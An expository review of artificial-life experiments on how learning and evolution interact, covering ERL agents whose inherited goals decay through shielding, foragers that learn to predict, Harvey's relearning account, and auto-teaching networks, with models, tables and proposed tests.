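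Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo note that many generations can occur within a trial, but they don't report how many did. If parents typically reproduce at about 333 steps old, which is how long a full energy store lasts, the settings imply roughly six generations in a trial that reaches the cap and fewer than three in a trial of median length for the combination. If parents reproduce at only 100 steps old, the numbers are about twenty and nine. Even with the large fitness differences in Hinton and Nowlan's model, selection needed about 20 generations to remove the wrong genes. Selection in the 2026 world probably had less time and a weaker signal. This would also fit the poor result for evolution alone, since mutations do damage from the first birth onwards.

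Survival in a short trial may also measure something other than long-term success. In the study by Gastaldo and colleagues, all the kinds of agent that survived in a given environment ended up with the same population size. The agents' behaviour affected whether a population got through a dangerous early period, but not its later size. Half of the full ERL populations in the re-run were extinct by step 888, so the re-run's ranking may mostly reflect which agents get through such a period. The 1991 average, with its far higher limit, gives much more weight to populations that got through the early period and went on evolving. It is mildly reassuring that both experiments produced the same order, but the re-run provides little evidence about whether evolved goals keep a population going for hundreds of generations.

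The results may also depend on the simulation's settings. Running 4,000 trials nearly eliminates the effect of random seeds, but every trial uses the same values for plant growth, carnivore damage and the energy needed to reproduce. The published table of settings also omits the number of agents at the start of a trial, which matters because a larger starting population is more likely to include an agent with a good goal. Nobody has published a version that varies these settings to test whether the ranking holds.

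Rankings in similar worlds can be unreliable. *Neuroevolution Arena* compared three ways of combining evolution and learning in creatures controlled by neural networks, on a grid also of 100 by 100 cells. The two versions with learning reached higher fitness during training than the purely evolutionary one. But when the trained networks were frozen and six types competed at once, the winner changed with the training run and with the random conditions of the contest. The survival measure chosen in advance could not separate the types, because they all got the lowest possible score.

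### Inherited goals or inherited habits

The 61-step benefit of adding evolution to learning cannot be attributed to inherited goals alone, because the agents also inherit starting behaviour, which could account for the entire benefit. A newborn whose parent started life drifting towards plants will tend to do so too, whatever goals it inherits.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also don't report the evolved evaluation weights, so it isn't known whether agents in the 12% of populations that reached the cap rated plants and energy more highly than the founders did, or carnivores more negatively. A simple check would have been to compare the average weights at the start and end of each trial, though the change might be small after so few generations.

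Two further conditions would separate the effect of inherited goals from that of inherited habits. Offspring would inherit only the evaluation network in one and only the action network in the other, with the remaining network starting out random. If inherited goals matter, populations that inherit the evaluation network should outlast those that only learn. Neither the 1991 comparison nor the re-run included either condition.

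## How one population's inherited goals changed before it died out

Ackley and Littman examined the genes of one successful population, which they let run far beyond their usual limit of a million steps, until it died out. According to Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, the effects that the 1991 paper reports from such long runs appeared after more than three million steps. That is over 900 generations at about 3,300 steps each, compared with perhaps six to twenty in the longest of the 2026 trials.

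In early generations, the agents relied on an inherited liking for food, which led each newborn to learn to approach it. Later generations approached food from birth, and the liking mattered less. Ackley and Littman blame the extinction on what then happened to the inherited goals, an effect they named shielding.

### Reading selection from variation

To find out which genes selection was protecting, Ackley and Littman compared how much different genes varied across the population. A gene's value doesn't show this. An agent may have a positive weight on plants because its ancestors needed one, or because of a mutation at its own birth. If a gene matters for survival, agents with damaged copies tend to die before they breed, so most living agents have similar versions. If it doesn't matter, mutations pile up and the versions drift apart.

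A simple model gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose each birth has a chance $\mu$ of damaging a certain gene, and agents with a damaged copy leave fewer offspring by a fraction $c$. If a share $p$ of the agents have a sound copy, the share in the next generation is

$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-\mu)}{1 - c\,(1-p)}$$

The share stops changing when the denominator equals $1-\mu$, which happens when the damaged share, $1-p$, equals $\mu/c$. With a 5% chance of damage at each birth, the population settles at these values:

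| Offspring lost through a damaged copy | Agents with a damaged copy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% or less | all |

The last row matters most for inherited goals. A gene can decay while it is still slightly useful, because mutations damage it faster than selection removes the damaged copies. If the damage doesn't affect fitness, 64% of agents have a damaged copy after 20 generations, so 900 generations are more than enough for the gene to decay. Mutations to real weights are less clear-cut, since they can also be tiny or beneficial.

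Low variation can also come from shared ancestry. In Harvey's re-runs of Hinton and Nowlan's model, much of the gene pool descended from one lucky ancestor, including genes that gave no selective advantage. A recent common ancestor should make all genes more alike, though, and Ackley and Littman found that variation differed between two groups of genes in the same agents. Chance could still produce such a difference when the groups are small, especially since crossover gives different genes different ancestors. In the 2026 layout, only four evaluation weights and eight action weights concern plants.

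High variation in a gene suggests that selection isn't holding it near one value, but the values need not be harmful. For example, evaluation weights of 1, 3 and 9 on plants vary a lot, yet an agent with any of them would like plants. Showing that goals have gone bad therefore requires the signs and sizes of the weights as well as their spread.

### From learned to inborn food-seeking

Mitchell and Forrest report that in earlier generations, the evaluation genes for being near food stayed relatively constant across the population, while the genes for the action network's starting weights varied more. Later in the run, the evaluation genes became more variable and the starting-weight genes more constant.

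The early pattern is what one would expect if agents had to learn to feed themselves. Two newborns with different starting tendencies can both learn to approach plants if both like being near them, so there is little selection for particular starting weights. But a newborn that dislikes plants learns to avoid them and probably starves.

Learning can therefore hide poor inborn behaviour from selection. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) observed a similar effect in simulated agents that decide when to reproduce. With suitable rewards, learning kept poorly adapted agents alive in conditions where evolution alone led to extinction.

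If learning hid these differences completely, selection would never favour agents that approach food from birth. But learning has costs. Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, writes the fitness of an agent that starts with behaviour $I$ and learns behaviour $J$ as

$$F = f(I) + B(I,J) - C(I,J)$$

where $f(I)$ is the fitness it would have without learning, $B$ is the benefit of the change in behaviour and $C$ is its cost. If some genotype could produce $J$ from birth, the benefit is $f(J) - f(I)$ and the formula becomes $F = f(J) - C(I,J)$. All the agents that end up with behaviour $J$ then differ only in how much it cost them to get there.

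Suppose an agent born a good forager leaves ten offspring, and one that must learn foraging from scratch leaves seven. An agent born with half the skill might leave nine, although all three end up equally good at foraging.

ERL has no direct penalty for learning, but beginners still waste time and make mistakes. In the 2026 version, every useless move uses 0.3 energy, and ten collisions with walls are enough to kill an agent that starts with full health. These losses matter because selection acts on an agent's whole life. If an experimenter measured each agent's fitness only after it finished learning, as happens in some simulations, the beginner in the example would score as well as the agent born with half the skill.

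A learned behaviour can become inborn only if mutation can produce it. Mayley points out that learning and evolution generally search different spaces, so two behaviours may be close for a learner but far apart genetically. ERL largely avoids this problem because learning changes the same action weights that the genome sets at birth, so a few mutations in the right direction can replace a little learning.

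Ackley and Littman interpret the reversal as a version of the Baldwin effect. In Mitchell and Forrest's summary, agents at first need to know that being near food is good so that they can learn to approach it. Later, an inborn tendency to approach food makes this knowledge less necessary. Mitchell and Forrest add that the agents' ability to learn the behaviour allowed it to become genetic.

The order of events alone doesn't establish this last claim. Mayley recounts an old dispute over the same point. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson suggested in 1953 that animals go on acquiring a trait during life until a favourable mutation happens to produce it. The biologist Conrad Waddington objected that on this account, the learning and the later mutation have no connection. In Ackley and Littman's world, learning had at least one plausible connection to the later mutations, because it kept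 the population alive longer and so gave them more time to occur. Populations that evolved without learning died out much sooner.

Learning may also have made partly correct action genes more valuable, as in Hinton and Nowlan's model, but the gene data don't separate this from the benefit of extra time to evolve. An experiment could separate them by keeping non-learning populations alive artificially, for example by giving both learning and non-learning populations extra food, and measuring how quickly inborn food-seeking evolved in each. Mitchell and Forrest wrote in 1993 that nobody had fully analysed the effect or determined how strong it was.

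### How shielding is supposed to work

Mayley's analysis assumes that learning and selection work towards the same measure of success. Nothing guarantees this in ERL, because agents learn from inherited goals that mutations can change. Shielding is an account of how the two can come apart. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe it as a well-adapted, hard-wired action network insulating badly adapted learning from selection. Applied to food, the account runs as follows:

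1. Agents that like food learn to approach it, and selection removes agents whose goals teach them otherwise.
2. Mutations produce agents that approach food from birth. These agents avoid much of the cost of learning, so they spread.
3. A liking for food now has little left to teach. Agents with altered goals do almost as well, so the evaluation genes begin to vary.
4. Mutations accumulate until many agents inherit goals that rate useful things as bad or dangerous things as good.
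5. Learning follows these goals and starts to undo the inborn behaviour.

The reversal in variability is good evidence that something like step 3 happened. It is much weaker evidence for steps 4 and 5, because a gene can vary without becoming harmful.

The account also has an internal tension, because a goal can still do harm when it can no longer help. Mayley's first formula still applies when learning makes behaviour worse, but the benefit $B$ is then negative. Suppose an agent with good inborn foraging has ten offspring. A perfect goal adds none because there is nothing left to learn, but a bad goal that teaches the agent to avoid plants might reduce that to four. Selection should therefore go on removing the worst goals. Shielding works only if good inborn behaviour resists bad lessons for most of an agent's life.

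Under ERL's learning rule, an output unit with probability $s$ changes its weights in proportion to $s(1-s)$, which is tiny when $s$ is close to 0 or 1. An agent with very strong inborn weights is therefore slow to learn different behavior. Its inborn behavior is "hard-wired" in this fairly exact sense, even though the program never stops the action network from learning.

A calculation shows how slow it can be. Take one output unit that produces a 1 when the agent should approach a plant, and a bad goal that always teaches it to produce a 0. If the plant input is 1 and only its weight changes, each lesson lowers the unit's weighted sum by $\eta s^2(1-s)$, which lowers the output itself by about $\eta s^3(1-s)^2$. The number of lessons needed to bring the output from $s_0$ down to a coin toss is then approximately

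$$N = \frac{1}{\eta}\int_{0.5}^{s_0} \frac{ds}{s^3(1-s)^2}$$

The learning rate in the 2026 version is 0.05, and mental rehearsal can repeat each lesson up to 20 times:

| Output at birth | Lessons without rehearsal | Lessons with 20 rounds each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 355 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 2,305 | 115 |
| 0.999 | 20,444 | 1,022 |

An agent that lives for 25,000 steps on plants alone must eat about 75 of them just to replace the energy it uses in moving. If it takes three steps towards each plant, a dislike of plants gives it about 225 lessons. Without rehearsal, an inborn output of 0.99 would easily last through these lessons. With full rehearsal, it would be gone about halfway through the agent's life, but an output of 0.999 would last.

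Shielding is therefore plausible under some settings and doubtful under others, but it doesn't need to be perfect for the goal to decay. An agent that loses its good habits halfway through a long life has probably reproduced many times already, so its bad goal reduces its offspring by less than the later damage would suggest. If that loss of offspring is smaller than the mutation rate, the goal still decays, as in the last row of the first table.

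Griffioen and colleagues provide separate evidence that learning can undo behaviour that selection favours. Their agents lost interest in mating when they learned from a reward based on energy, and a special reward that was always positive for mating fixed this. ERL agents reproduce automatically, so they cannot lose offspring through a loss of interest in mating, but they can learn to stop feeding or to stop avoiding danger.

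### Plants, carnivores and the extinction

Shielding should protect some bad goals better than others. An agent has to approach plants throughout its life, so a dislike of plants frequently trains it not to eat. An agent that is good at avoiding carnivores meets them less often, so a liking for carnivores would have fewer chances to do harm, and selection would remove it more slowly.

Suppose an agent inherits a strong tendency to flee carnivores and a positive evaluation weight on them. Each successful escape increases its distance from the carnivore, so its evaluation falls and the learning rule makes it less likely to repeat the move that saved it. After enough escapes, the agent may hesitate or even approach. In the 2026 version, each attack removes 0.1 health, so ten attacks would kill it. A liking for carnivores could therefore remain nearly harmless for a long time and then become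 fatal, especially for agents that have survived many encounters.

Bad goals can also harm newborns whose action genes are damaged by mutation. When goals are good, learning can make up for some of this damage. For example, a newborn that is slow to approach plants improves because it likes them. With bad goals, learning makes the same newborn worse. A population with bad goals may look healthy as long as most agents inherit good behaviour, but learning no longer protects it against mutations in that behaviour or changes in the world that make the behaviour less useful.

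Even so, it is unclear why the population couldn't recover. Selection against bad goals becomes stronger once they begin to kill agents. Drift also leaves plenty of variation to select from. Even if the signs of the four plant weights became completely random, about one agent in 16 would still like plants in every direction. For the population to die out, either the harm must spread faster than the remaining good goals can, or the population must be so small that it loses those goals by chance.

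The population may also have died out for reasons that had little to do with its goals. Any finite population can have bad luck, such as a shortage of plants while carnivores are common. If a successful population had a constant 25% risk of extinction in every million steps, it would have a 42% chance of lasting more than three million steps, but it would still die out eventually. A single extinction is not enough to tell whether the population faced a constant risk like this or became more fragile over time.

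Ackley and Littman also chose their explanation after watching the population die. This is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but so many genes change over a long run that one of the changes could seem to explain the extinction by chance. The shift in the food genes is better supported because it rests on a measured contrast that fits a known mechanism. The link between shielding and the extinction needs further evidence from other populations.

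### How to test it

Swapping genes between generations would be a fairly direct test. An experimenter could save genomes from the early part of a long run, when agents still had to learn to feed, and from shortly before extinction. New agents would then receive their action genes from one period and their evaluation genes from the other. If shielding is the right explanation, the four combinations should behave differently:

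| Action genes | Evaluation genes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | Agents learn to feed themselves |
| Early | Late | Agents fail, because they need to learn and their goals mislead them |
| Late | Early | Agents do well from birth and continue to do well |
| Late | Late | Agents start well and get worse as they learn |

If the late inherited goals are harmful, switching off learning should lengthen the lives of agents with late genes in both networks. If it shortens their lives instead, their goals are still useful overall. Comparing agents of different ages would also test this, since the damage should grow with experience.

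These tests would show whether the late goals were harmful, but not whether good inborn behaviour had allowed them to decay. To test that, an experimenter could give every newborn random starting weights in its action network and let the evaluation genes evolve as usual. Agents would then always need their goals in order to learn, so selection should preserve the goals. If the goals decayed just as quickly, shielding would not be the cause. To test the link with extinction, the experimenter could restore the early evaluation genes in half of a large set of ageing populations and see whether those populations lasted longer than the others.

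None of this requires new techniques, since Ackley had already edited evolved agents' genes by hand for another purpose, according to *Out of Control*. No published experiment seems to apply such edits to shielding. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's trials stop at 2,000 steps, so they leave to future work whether shielding also appears in their rule-based agents.

Computing time for a single run is no longer a serious obstacle. The 4,000 trials of neural agents with learning and evolution total about 4.3 million steps, more than a single run of three million steps, although a long-lived population may contain more agents and so take longer to simulate. Finding enough suitable populations could be harder. Only 12% of those trials still had living agents after 2,000 steps, and a proper test would need dozens of populations that last about a thousand times as long.

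## Agents that learn one task and are selected for another

In Ackley and Littman's world, inherited goals can mutate, so it is hard to tell whether a population died out because its goals had decayed or for some other reason. Nolfi, Elman and Parisi (1994), in *Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by giving every creature the same fixed learning goal, which was not fitness. Selection favours the creatures that eat the most, but during life they learn only to predict what they will sense next. (Nolfi and Parisi also ran experiments in which the learning targets themselves evolve.)

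### The prediction experiment

Each creature lives on a grid with ten food tokens and eats a token by stepping on it. Nolfi and Floreano describe its network as having four inputs, seven hidden units and four outputs. Two inputs give the angle and distance of the nearest food, and the other two encode the move the creature is about to make (turn left, turn right, step forward or stay still). Two outputs predict the angle and distance of the nearest food after that move, and the other two determine the next move.

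The creature then moves and senses the result, which back-propagation uses as the teaching input for the prediction. The environment supplies the right answer at every step, so nobody has to judge whether the creature is doing well.

This learning changes the weights from the inputs to the hidden units and from the hidden units to the prediction outputs. The weights from the hidden units to the move outputs keep their inherited values for life. Learning to predict can therefore affect foraging only through the hidden layer, which the two tasks share.

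Creatures were selected by an explicit fitness score, the number of tokens they ate. The best 20 of the 100 creatures in each generation left five copies each, and mutation changed five randomly chosen weights in every copy. Offspring inherited their parent's starting weights but nothing the parent had learned. Nolfi and colleagues ran ten replications with prediction learning and ten without.

After a few generations, creatures that learned to predict also got better at finding food during their lives. Populations that learned ate more on average than those that did not, significantly so from generation 25 onwards, but the best individuals did no better with learning than without it. Creatures in later generations predicted no better at birth than those in the first, but they learned to predict better from the same experience. Selection for eating had therefore made the creatures better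 at learning to predict, even though prediction never counted towards fitness.

### Dynamically correlated surfaces

Nolfi and colleagues explain the benefit by picturing every possible set of weights as a point on a map with two landscapes above it. Height on one landscape is the amount of food eaten, and height on the other is the accuracy of prediction. Learning moves a creature uphill on the prediction landscape, which may improve or worsen its foraging depending on where it started. The two landscapes are dynamically correlated in a region if climbing the prediction landscape from there tends to improve foraging too.

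Suppose two newborns each find ten food tokens per period. As they learn to predict, one improves to 30 tokens and the other falls to five. Selection depends on the food found over a whole life, so it favours the first, although both foraged equally well at birth. Over many generations, selection produces starting weights from which learning to predict also improves foraging.

Learning only has to help on average over a life. Evolved creatures reached their best foraging very early, and further learning lowered the amount they ate in the last part of life. Such learning can still persist under selection if the earlier gains are larger than the later losses. Selection also doesn't act on what learning would do after the normal end of life, so a creature that lived twice as long might forage much worse. The learning goal matches fitness only over roughly the amount of learning that the creature's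 ancestors went through.

According to Nolfi and Floreano, the same kind of benefit appeared in other simulations where the learning task had no evident connection with the task under selection. This suggests that the benefit of prediction doesn't depend on the two tasks both involving food location. Inman Harvey, who had also re-run Hinton and Nowlan's model, proposed a more general cause.

### Harvey's relearning account

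Selection in this experiment is very strong. Without mutation, the best creature would have five copies in the next generation and 25 in the one after. Those 25 would be enough to take all 20 parental places, so its descendants could fill the population in three generations. Most creatures are therefore near-copies of a recent winner, with a few weights changed by mutation. Harvey argued in 1996 that learning helps by moving the changed weights part of the way back toward their earlier values, and that learning nearly any new task would do this.

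The geometrical argument comes from Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*. Let $A$ be the weights of an ideal forager, $B$ a mutated copy at distance $r$ from $A$, and $C$ the weights for perfect prediction, at distance $d$ from $A$. Assume that foraging gets worse with distance from $A$ and that training moves the weights in a straight line from $B$ towards $C$. All the possible positions of $B$ form a sphere around $A$. If $C$ is inside the sphere, training always brings the creature closer to $A$ at first. If $C$ is outside, it does so unless $B$ happens to lie on the cap of the sphere that faces $C$. With $n$ weights, the probability of landing on that cap is

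$$q = \frac{\int_0^{\theta} \sin^{n-2}\phi \, d\phi}{\int_0^{\pi} \sin^{n-2}\phi \, d\phi}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{r}{d}$$

The probability that training moves the wrong way from the start is always below one half, and it falls as the number of weights grows. If $C$ is five times as far from $A$ as $B$ is, the probability is 44% with two weights, 15% with 28 (the number of connections between the inputs and hidden units in the foraging network) and 2% with 100.

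The argument concerns only the first part of the path, however. In a simpler model from 1997, Harvey replaced each network with a list of 50 numbers. Fitness depended on the distance to one target, and learning moved the list a fraction $\delta$ of the way towards another. If mutations scatter the creatures evenly around $A$, their average squared distance from it after learning is

$$(1-\delta)^2 r^2 + \delta^2 d^2$$

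Learning shrinks the first term by undoing part of the mutation, but increases the second by pulling the creature towards the wrong target. A small enough amount of learning always helps on average, but it does harm once $\delta$ exceeds $2r^2/(r^2+d^2)$. With $d = 5r$, this threshold is about 8% of the way to $C$. Relearning therefore works best with large mutations and little learning. It cannot help a creature that is already at $A$, which fits the finding that learning raised average but not peak fitness.

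The effect occurs in real networks, though less reliably than the geometry suggests. Harvey and Stone trained a network with 100 hidden units on 100 associations, disturbed its weights with random noise and then trained it on five new associations. Performance on the original task improved in 65% of 380 runs after the first round of new training, and more than half of the runs still showed an improvement after 50 rounds. When they disturbed the weights by teaching the network something else, 63% improved at first, but the share fell below half after the fifth round. According to the formula, initial improvement should be almost certain with about 2,000 connections, unless $C$ were very far away. Harvey and Stone attribute the shortfall to their simplified assumptions, since real training does not follow a straight line.

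### Creatures that had never learned

If learning repairs mutated weights regardless of the task, it should also help creatures whose ancestors never learned, because they carry mutations too. Nolfi tested this in *How learning and evolution interact* (1999), a reply to Harvey. As Nolfi and Floreano describe the test, he evolved creatures with the same network but no learning, and then made them learn to predict for the first time. Their foraging became significantly worse.

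Carse and Oreland, in *A Note on Learning and Evolution in Neural Networks*, rebuilt the simulation independently and ran it 20 times for 50 generations under each condition. They then took the best creature from each final population and tested it with learning switched on and off. They also tested 2,000 mutated copies of each. The table gives the average number of tokens eaten in a life of 5,000 actions:

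| Test | Evolved without learning | Evolved with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original, learning off | 674 | 490 |
| Original, learning on | 242 | 646 |
| Mutated copies, learning off | 351 | 315 |
| Mutated copies, learning on | 192 | 406 |

The same training raises one group's food intake by about a third and cuts the other's by almost two thirds. The value of prediction as a learning goal for a forager therefore depends on the creature's starting weights, which selection had fitted to that goal in the learning populations. This strongly supports the idea that the learners start in dynamically correlated regions.

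These results count against Harvey's account. If it were right, learning would have repaired the mutated copies in the first column, but it made them worse. In the second column, learning added 91 tokens for mutated copies and 156 for the originals, which had no new mutations to repair. Relearning may help briefly in a way that lifetime totals don't show, but a brief gain followed by a larger loss cannot explain why learning populations ate more over their whole lives.

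Carse and Oreland also had mutated copies of the learners predict the angle to the food anticlockwise instead of clockwise, and the copies' foraging declined. This is weaker evidence against Harvey, because the new target is the reverse of the old one, whereas his argument is about unrelated tasks.

Dynamic correlation doesn't explain why the learning populations had the higher average. When each group is tested under the conditions in which it evolved, the best creatures perform about equally well, at 674 and 646 tokens. The learners have an advantage only in the mutated copies, at 406 tokens against 351. Carse and Oreland found the same pattern during the runs. The 20 parents chosen in each generation ate practically the same amount with and without learning, and the populations differed only after mutation changed the offspring.

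Learning somehow made populations more resistant to mutation, but repair during life doesn't seem to be the reason. The resistance seems to be at least partly in the inherited weights, because even with learning switched off, mutation reduced the food intake of the learners' descendants by only 36%, compared with 48% for the other group. The comparison is not quite fair, since the learners forage worse without learning and so have less food to lose.

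Carse and Oreland tentatively attribute it to how the network chooses moves. The program rounds each move output to 0 or 1, so a change in the outputs from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 turns "turn left" into "turn right". A creature that never learns can have outputs close to the rounding threshold without penalty, but a small mutation may ruin its offspring. A learner's weights change during its life, so being near the threshold is likely to harm the learner itself, and selection can remove it.

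The measurements fit this explanation. Outputs were on average 0.24 from the threshold in learners and 0.21 in non-learners, and creatures that operated closer to it lost more from mutation. But Carse and Oreland measured the learners with learning switched on, so learning itself may have produced some of the difference. They also did not try a network without the threshold, which would be the obvious test.

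Nolfi's claim that learning and evolution interact holds up, since the benefit depends on selection having acted on learners. But his account of the two surfaces only describes where those learners start, and explaining why their populations eat more requires something like resistance to mutation. Harvey's effect is real and may matter in simulations with larger mutations or less learning, but it doesn't explain the benefit in this one.

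The geometry of relearning and selection for good starting points can also work together. In *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, Stone (2007) evolved simple networks whose fitness depended on 20 associations, but the networks practised only ten of them during life. Selection found starting weights from which practising those ten also corrected the others. The error on the unpractised half was close to zero after about 30 generations. In a control where practice on one half could not affect the other, the error took about 60 generations to fall to a low level. When Stone replaced the practised half with a new random set every generation, evolution was slower than with no learning at all. Selection can fit starting weights to a learning task only if the task stays the same for long enough. Stone's learning task was part of what fitness measured, though,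 so it had less room to conflict with fitness than the task Nolfi's foragers learned.

It isn't clear how far the original benefit extends beyond the grid. In *Learning and Evolution in a Continuous Environment*, Nayak and Fox evolved simulated robots that collected pucks in a circular arena. Over 50 generations, the average number of pucks collected did not differ significantly between learning and non-learning populations, and the best non-learning robots collected more. This is weak evidence against a general benefit, because each population had only 20 robots and the simulator crashed repeatedly. However, the best robot from each population did much better under the condition in which it had evolved, as in Carse and Oreland's table.

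### Why foraging did not become fully inborn

The learners in the table get about a quarter less food when learning is switched off. Mayley's simulations help to explain why selection need not make the skill inborn, although this seems to have happened with food-seeking in Ackley and Littman's world.

Mayley used populations of 100 creatures with 20 binary genes. Fitness was the number of 1s in a creature's traits, and learning let a creature correct one wrong trait. In the simplest version, the traits were a direct copy of the genes. When learning had no fitness penalty, the populations reached the maximum score, but only about 15% of the creatures had all the correct genes. The rest relied on learning for the last trait. When Mayley subtracted half a point from the fitness of every creature that used learning, about 90% had all the correct genes.

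In another version, he scrambled the relation between genes and traits so that changing one gene changed 19 of the 20 traits. A trait that a learner could reach in one step then took many mutations to evolve. Learning still improved each creature's score a little, but it no longer guided the population to the best solution, and penalizing it made almost no difference to what evolved. In later work that varied both factors systematically, Mayley found that learned behaviour became inborn more readily when the penalty for learning was larger and when small changes through learning corresponded to small genetic changes. In some situations, the penalty for learning outweighed its benefit.

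Nolfi's foragers reach their best performance very early in life, so they lose little food while learning. Back-propagation also adjusts many weights together in a consistent direction, whereas mutation changes five at random. A few rounds of learning can therefore produce a change that would take a prohibitively long series of mutations.

Mayley's analysis assumes that learning and selection share a measure of success. It also assumes that creatures can stop learning once they have mastered the task or evolve to do without learning. The foragers can do neither. In Carse and Oreland's version, the learning rate is fixed at 0.2 and is not inherited. Prediction also never becomes perfect, because the network senses only the nearest food token and has no information about where the next one will be after the creature eats it. The errors keep changing the weights that control foraging, even late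 in life, when the creature would eat more if it stopped learning.

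## Networks that inherit their own teacher

The foragers that learned to predict got the right answer from the environment at every step, so they could not inherit a bad learning goal. In other experiments from the early 1990s, the learning target evolves, so each creature is born with its own teacher, which can be wrong.

### Learning from an inherited response

Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller published an early example in 1991. *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (Le, 2019) describes it as an imaginary underwater world where each creature sits in one of two feeding patches and decides whether to eat the substances that float past. Some are food and some are poison, and each is red or green. The creature gets no feedback that would let it tell food from poison, so it has to learn by association which colour goes with food.

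The creatures use Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two units that are active at the same time. This rule needs no target or reward, but nothing in it favours food over poison. If a newborn eats at random, its eating unit is active equally often with red and with green, and the creature learns nothing useful. Something has to make it eat food slightly more often than poison before it knows anything about colour.

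An inherited response to a less reliable cue can train a network to use a more reliable one. Suppose that 75% of food and 25% of poison smells sweet, and that creatures are born eating whatever smells sweet. Their learning rule strengthens a connection when both of its units are active and weakens it when only one is. In a patch where food is red and poison is green, the eating unit is active for three quarters of the red items and one quarter of the green ones, so the connection from red grows and the one from green shrinks. Once colour outweighs smell, the creature is right nearly every time. In a patch where the colours are reversed, creatures with the same inherited response learn to eat green items instead.

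The inherited liking for the sweet smell is the teacher, so a creature born liking the other smell would learn to eat poison just as efficiently. In Todd and Miller's experiment, Hebbian learning combined with evolution did better than either alone. This would be expected if evolution can find the right innate response but can't fix what a colour means when that differs between patches.

Nolfi and Floreano describe a robot that inherits even less. Its genome gives each of its 27 connections a sign, a learning rate and one of four Hebbian rules, but the connection strengths start out small and random. The best robots still learned to drive around a looping corridor in fewer than ten cycles of sensing and moving. They relied on simple inborn movements, such as backing up until they met an object and then turning until the right-hand sensors became active. These movements produced the sensory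 input that the robots needed to learn the rest of the behavior through the Hebbian rules.

### Auto-teaching networks

In 1993, Nolfi and Parisi gave the teacher its own network. According to Cosgrove-Davies and Wootters's *An Examination of Hypotheses Regarding Learning and Evolution* (2008), the motivation was that no external teacher imposes a goal on an organism in nature, so its goals must originate inside it.

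An auto-teaching network has two parts that receive the same inputs $x_i$. The outputs $o_j$ of the standard part control the creature's movements. The teaching part has one output $t_j$ for each of these, which serves as its teaching input. In the simplest version, without hidden units, the calculation at each step is

$$o_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}x_i\Big), \qquad t_j = f\Big(\sum_i W_{ij}x_i\Big), \qquad \Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(t_j - o_j)\,x_i$$

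where $f$ is the function that turns a unit's weighted sum into its output. The creature inherits both sets of weights. Learning changes the standard weights $w_{ij}$ during life, while the teaching weights $W_{ij}$ stay fixed and change only by mutation between generations. The layout is close to Ackley and Littman's, except that the fixed part produces a target for each action unit instead of a single evaluation.

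The 1993 task was foraging on a grid. *Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures*, by Robinson and Bullinaria, reports that the auto-teaching networks, which had hidden units and sensed the direction and distance of the nearest food, did better than networks whose evolved weights stayed fixed for life. But it also cites a 1993 study by Williams and Bounds in which simple networks without a hidden layer beat the auto-teaching ones on a similar task. The learning may therefore have made up for an unnecessarily complicated network. Every creature faced the same kind of environment, so a search strategy that worked at birth would have kept working for life.

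The design also looks redundant. Learning makes the standard part's outputs more like those of the teaching part. If the teaching part already contains good responses, evolution could use them to drive the creature directly.

### One teacher for two environments

Nolfi and Parisi (1996), in *Learning to Adapt to Changing Environments in Evolving Neural Networks*, set a task in which learning is useful. A small wheeled robot has to find a target 2 cm across in a 60 by 20 cm arena. It cannot sense the target, so it has to explore as much of the floor as possible without hitting a wall. Its infrared sensors detect dark walls from about 1 cm away and bright walls from about 6 cm. A robot among dark walls should turn away at the first faint signal, but if it does the same among bright walls, it will never search the edges of the arena.

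The walls changed colour every generation, so a lineage had to cope with both colours. In the settings Cosgrove-Davies and Wootters report, each of 100 robots had ten trials of up to 500 steps and scored 500 minus the number of steps it took to reach the target. The best 20 each left five copies with 10% of the weights mutated, and this cycle ran for 1,000 generations. The networks had four inputs, two motor outputs, two teaching outputs and no hidden units.

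Robots that learned outperformed robots with fixed weights, and they did better in the environment where they had learned than in the other one. At birth, however, they were worse than the fixed robots. Nolfi and Floreano recount three tests that show how much the two sets of inherited weights depend on each other:

- With random starting weights and the evolved teacher, robots still learned to match the teaching inputs more closely, but they stayed poor explorers all their lives.
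- With evolved starting weights and a random teacher, learning destroyed whatever ability they had at birth.
- When the teaching outputs drove the wheels directly, performance fell significantly.

The last test answers the suspicion of redundancy. The evolved teaching inputs were not good responses, although learning from them produced good responses.

The same teacher can have different effects in the two arenas because the sensory input differs. Average sensor activation was 0.11 among dark walls and 0.24 among bright ones. In a simplified network with one sensor held at activation $a$ and an output equal to its weighted sum, each step closes a fraction $\eta a^2$ of the gap between a standard weight and the matching teaching weight. Learning would then be about 4.8 times as fast among bright walls, so a robot there would close about 96% of the gap in the time its twin in the dark arena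 took to close half. Identical newborns would end up behaving differently even if their teacher rated every situation in the same way.

The robots also influence what they learn from. At birth, the robots evolved to learn moved in a way that made their sensor activity differ more between the two arenas than the fixed robots' did. Nolfi and Floreano call this a predisposition to select useful learning experiences.

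Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. Cosgrove-Davies and Wootters simulated a larger robot that at first could not detect dark walls before crashing into them. After they made the task easier, learning gave no significant benefit, and robots that failed to find the target behaved more and more erratically. Their version used half the original population size and six trials per robot, so it is weak evidence against the original result.

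In *Robustness in the long run*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag stayed closer to the 1996 settings and got similar learning curves. They could not fully reproduce the results, because a robot's score varied so much with its starting position. They then let the evolved robots keep learning for 1,000 trials instead of ten. Most began to hit the walls repeatedly, one immediately after the tenth trial. The best robots from the final populations crashed in 400 trials on average, and even the most reliable crashed in 142.

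Godzik and colleagues point out that selection had no influence on what happened after the tenth trial. The test with the teaching outputs suggests why the later behaviour was so bad. Learning continues until the robot's responses match its teaching inputs, which were poor. Evolution had selected a starting point and a direction of learning that gave good behaviour for ten trials on the way to those poor responses.

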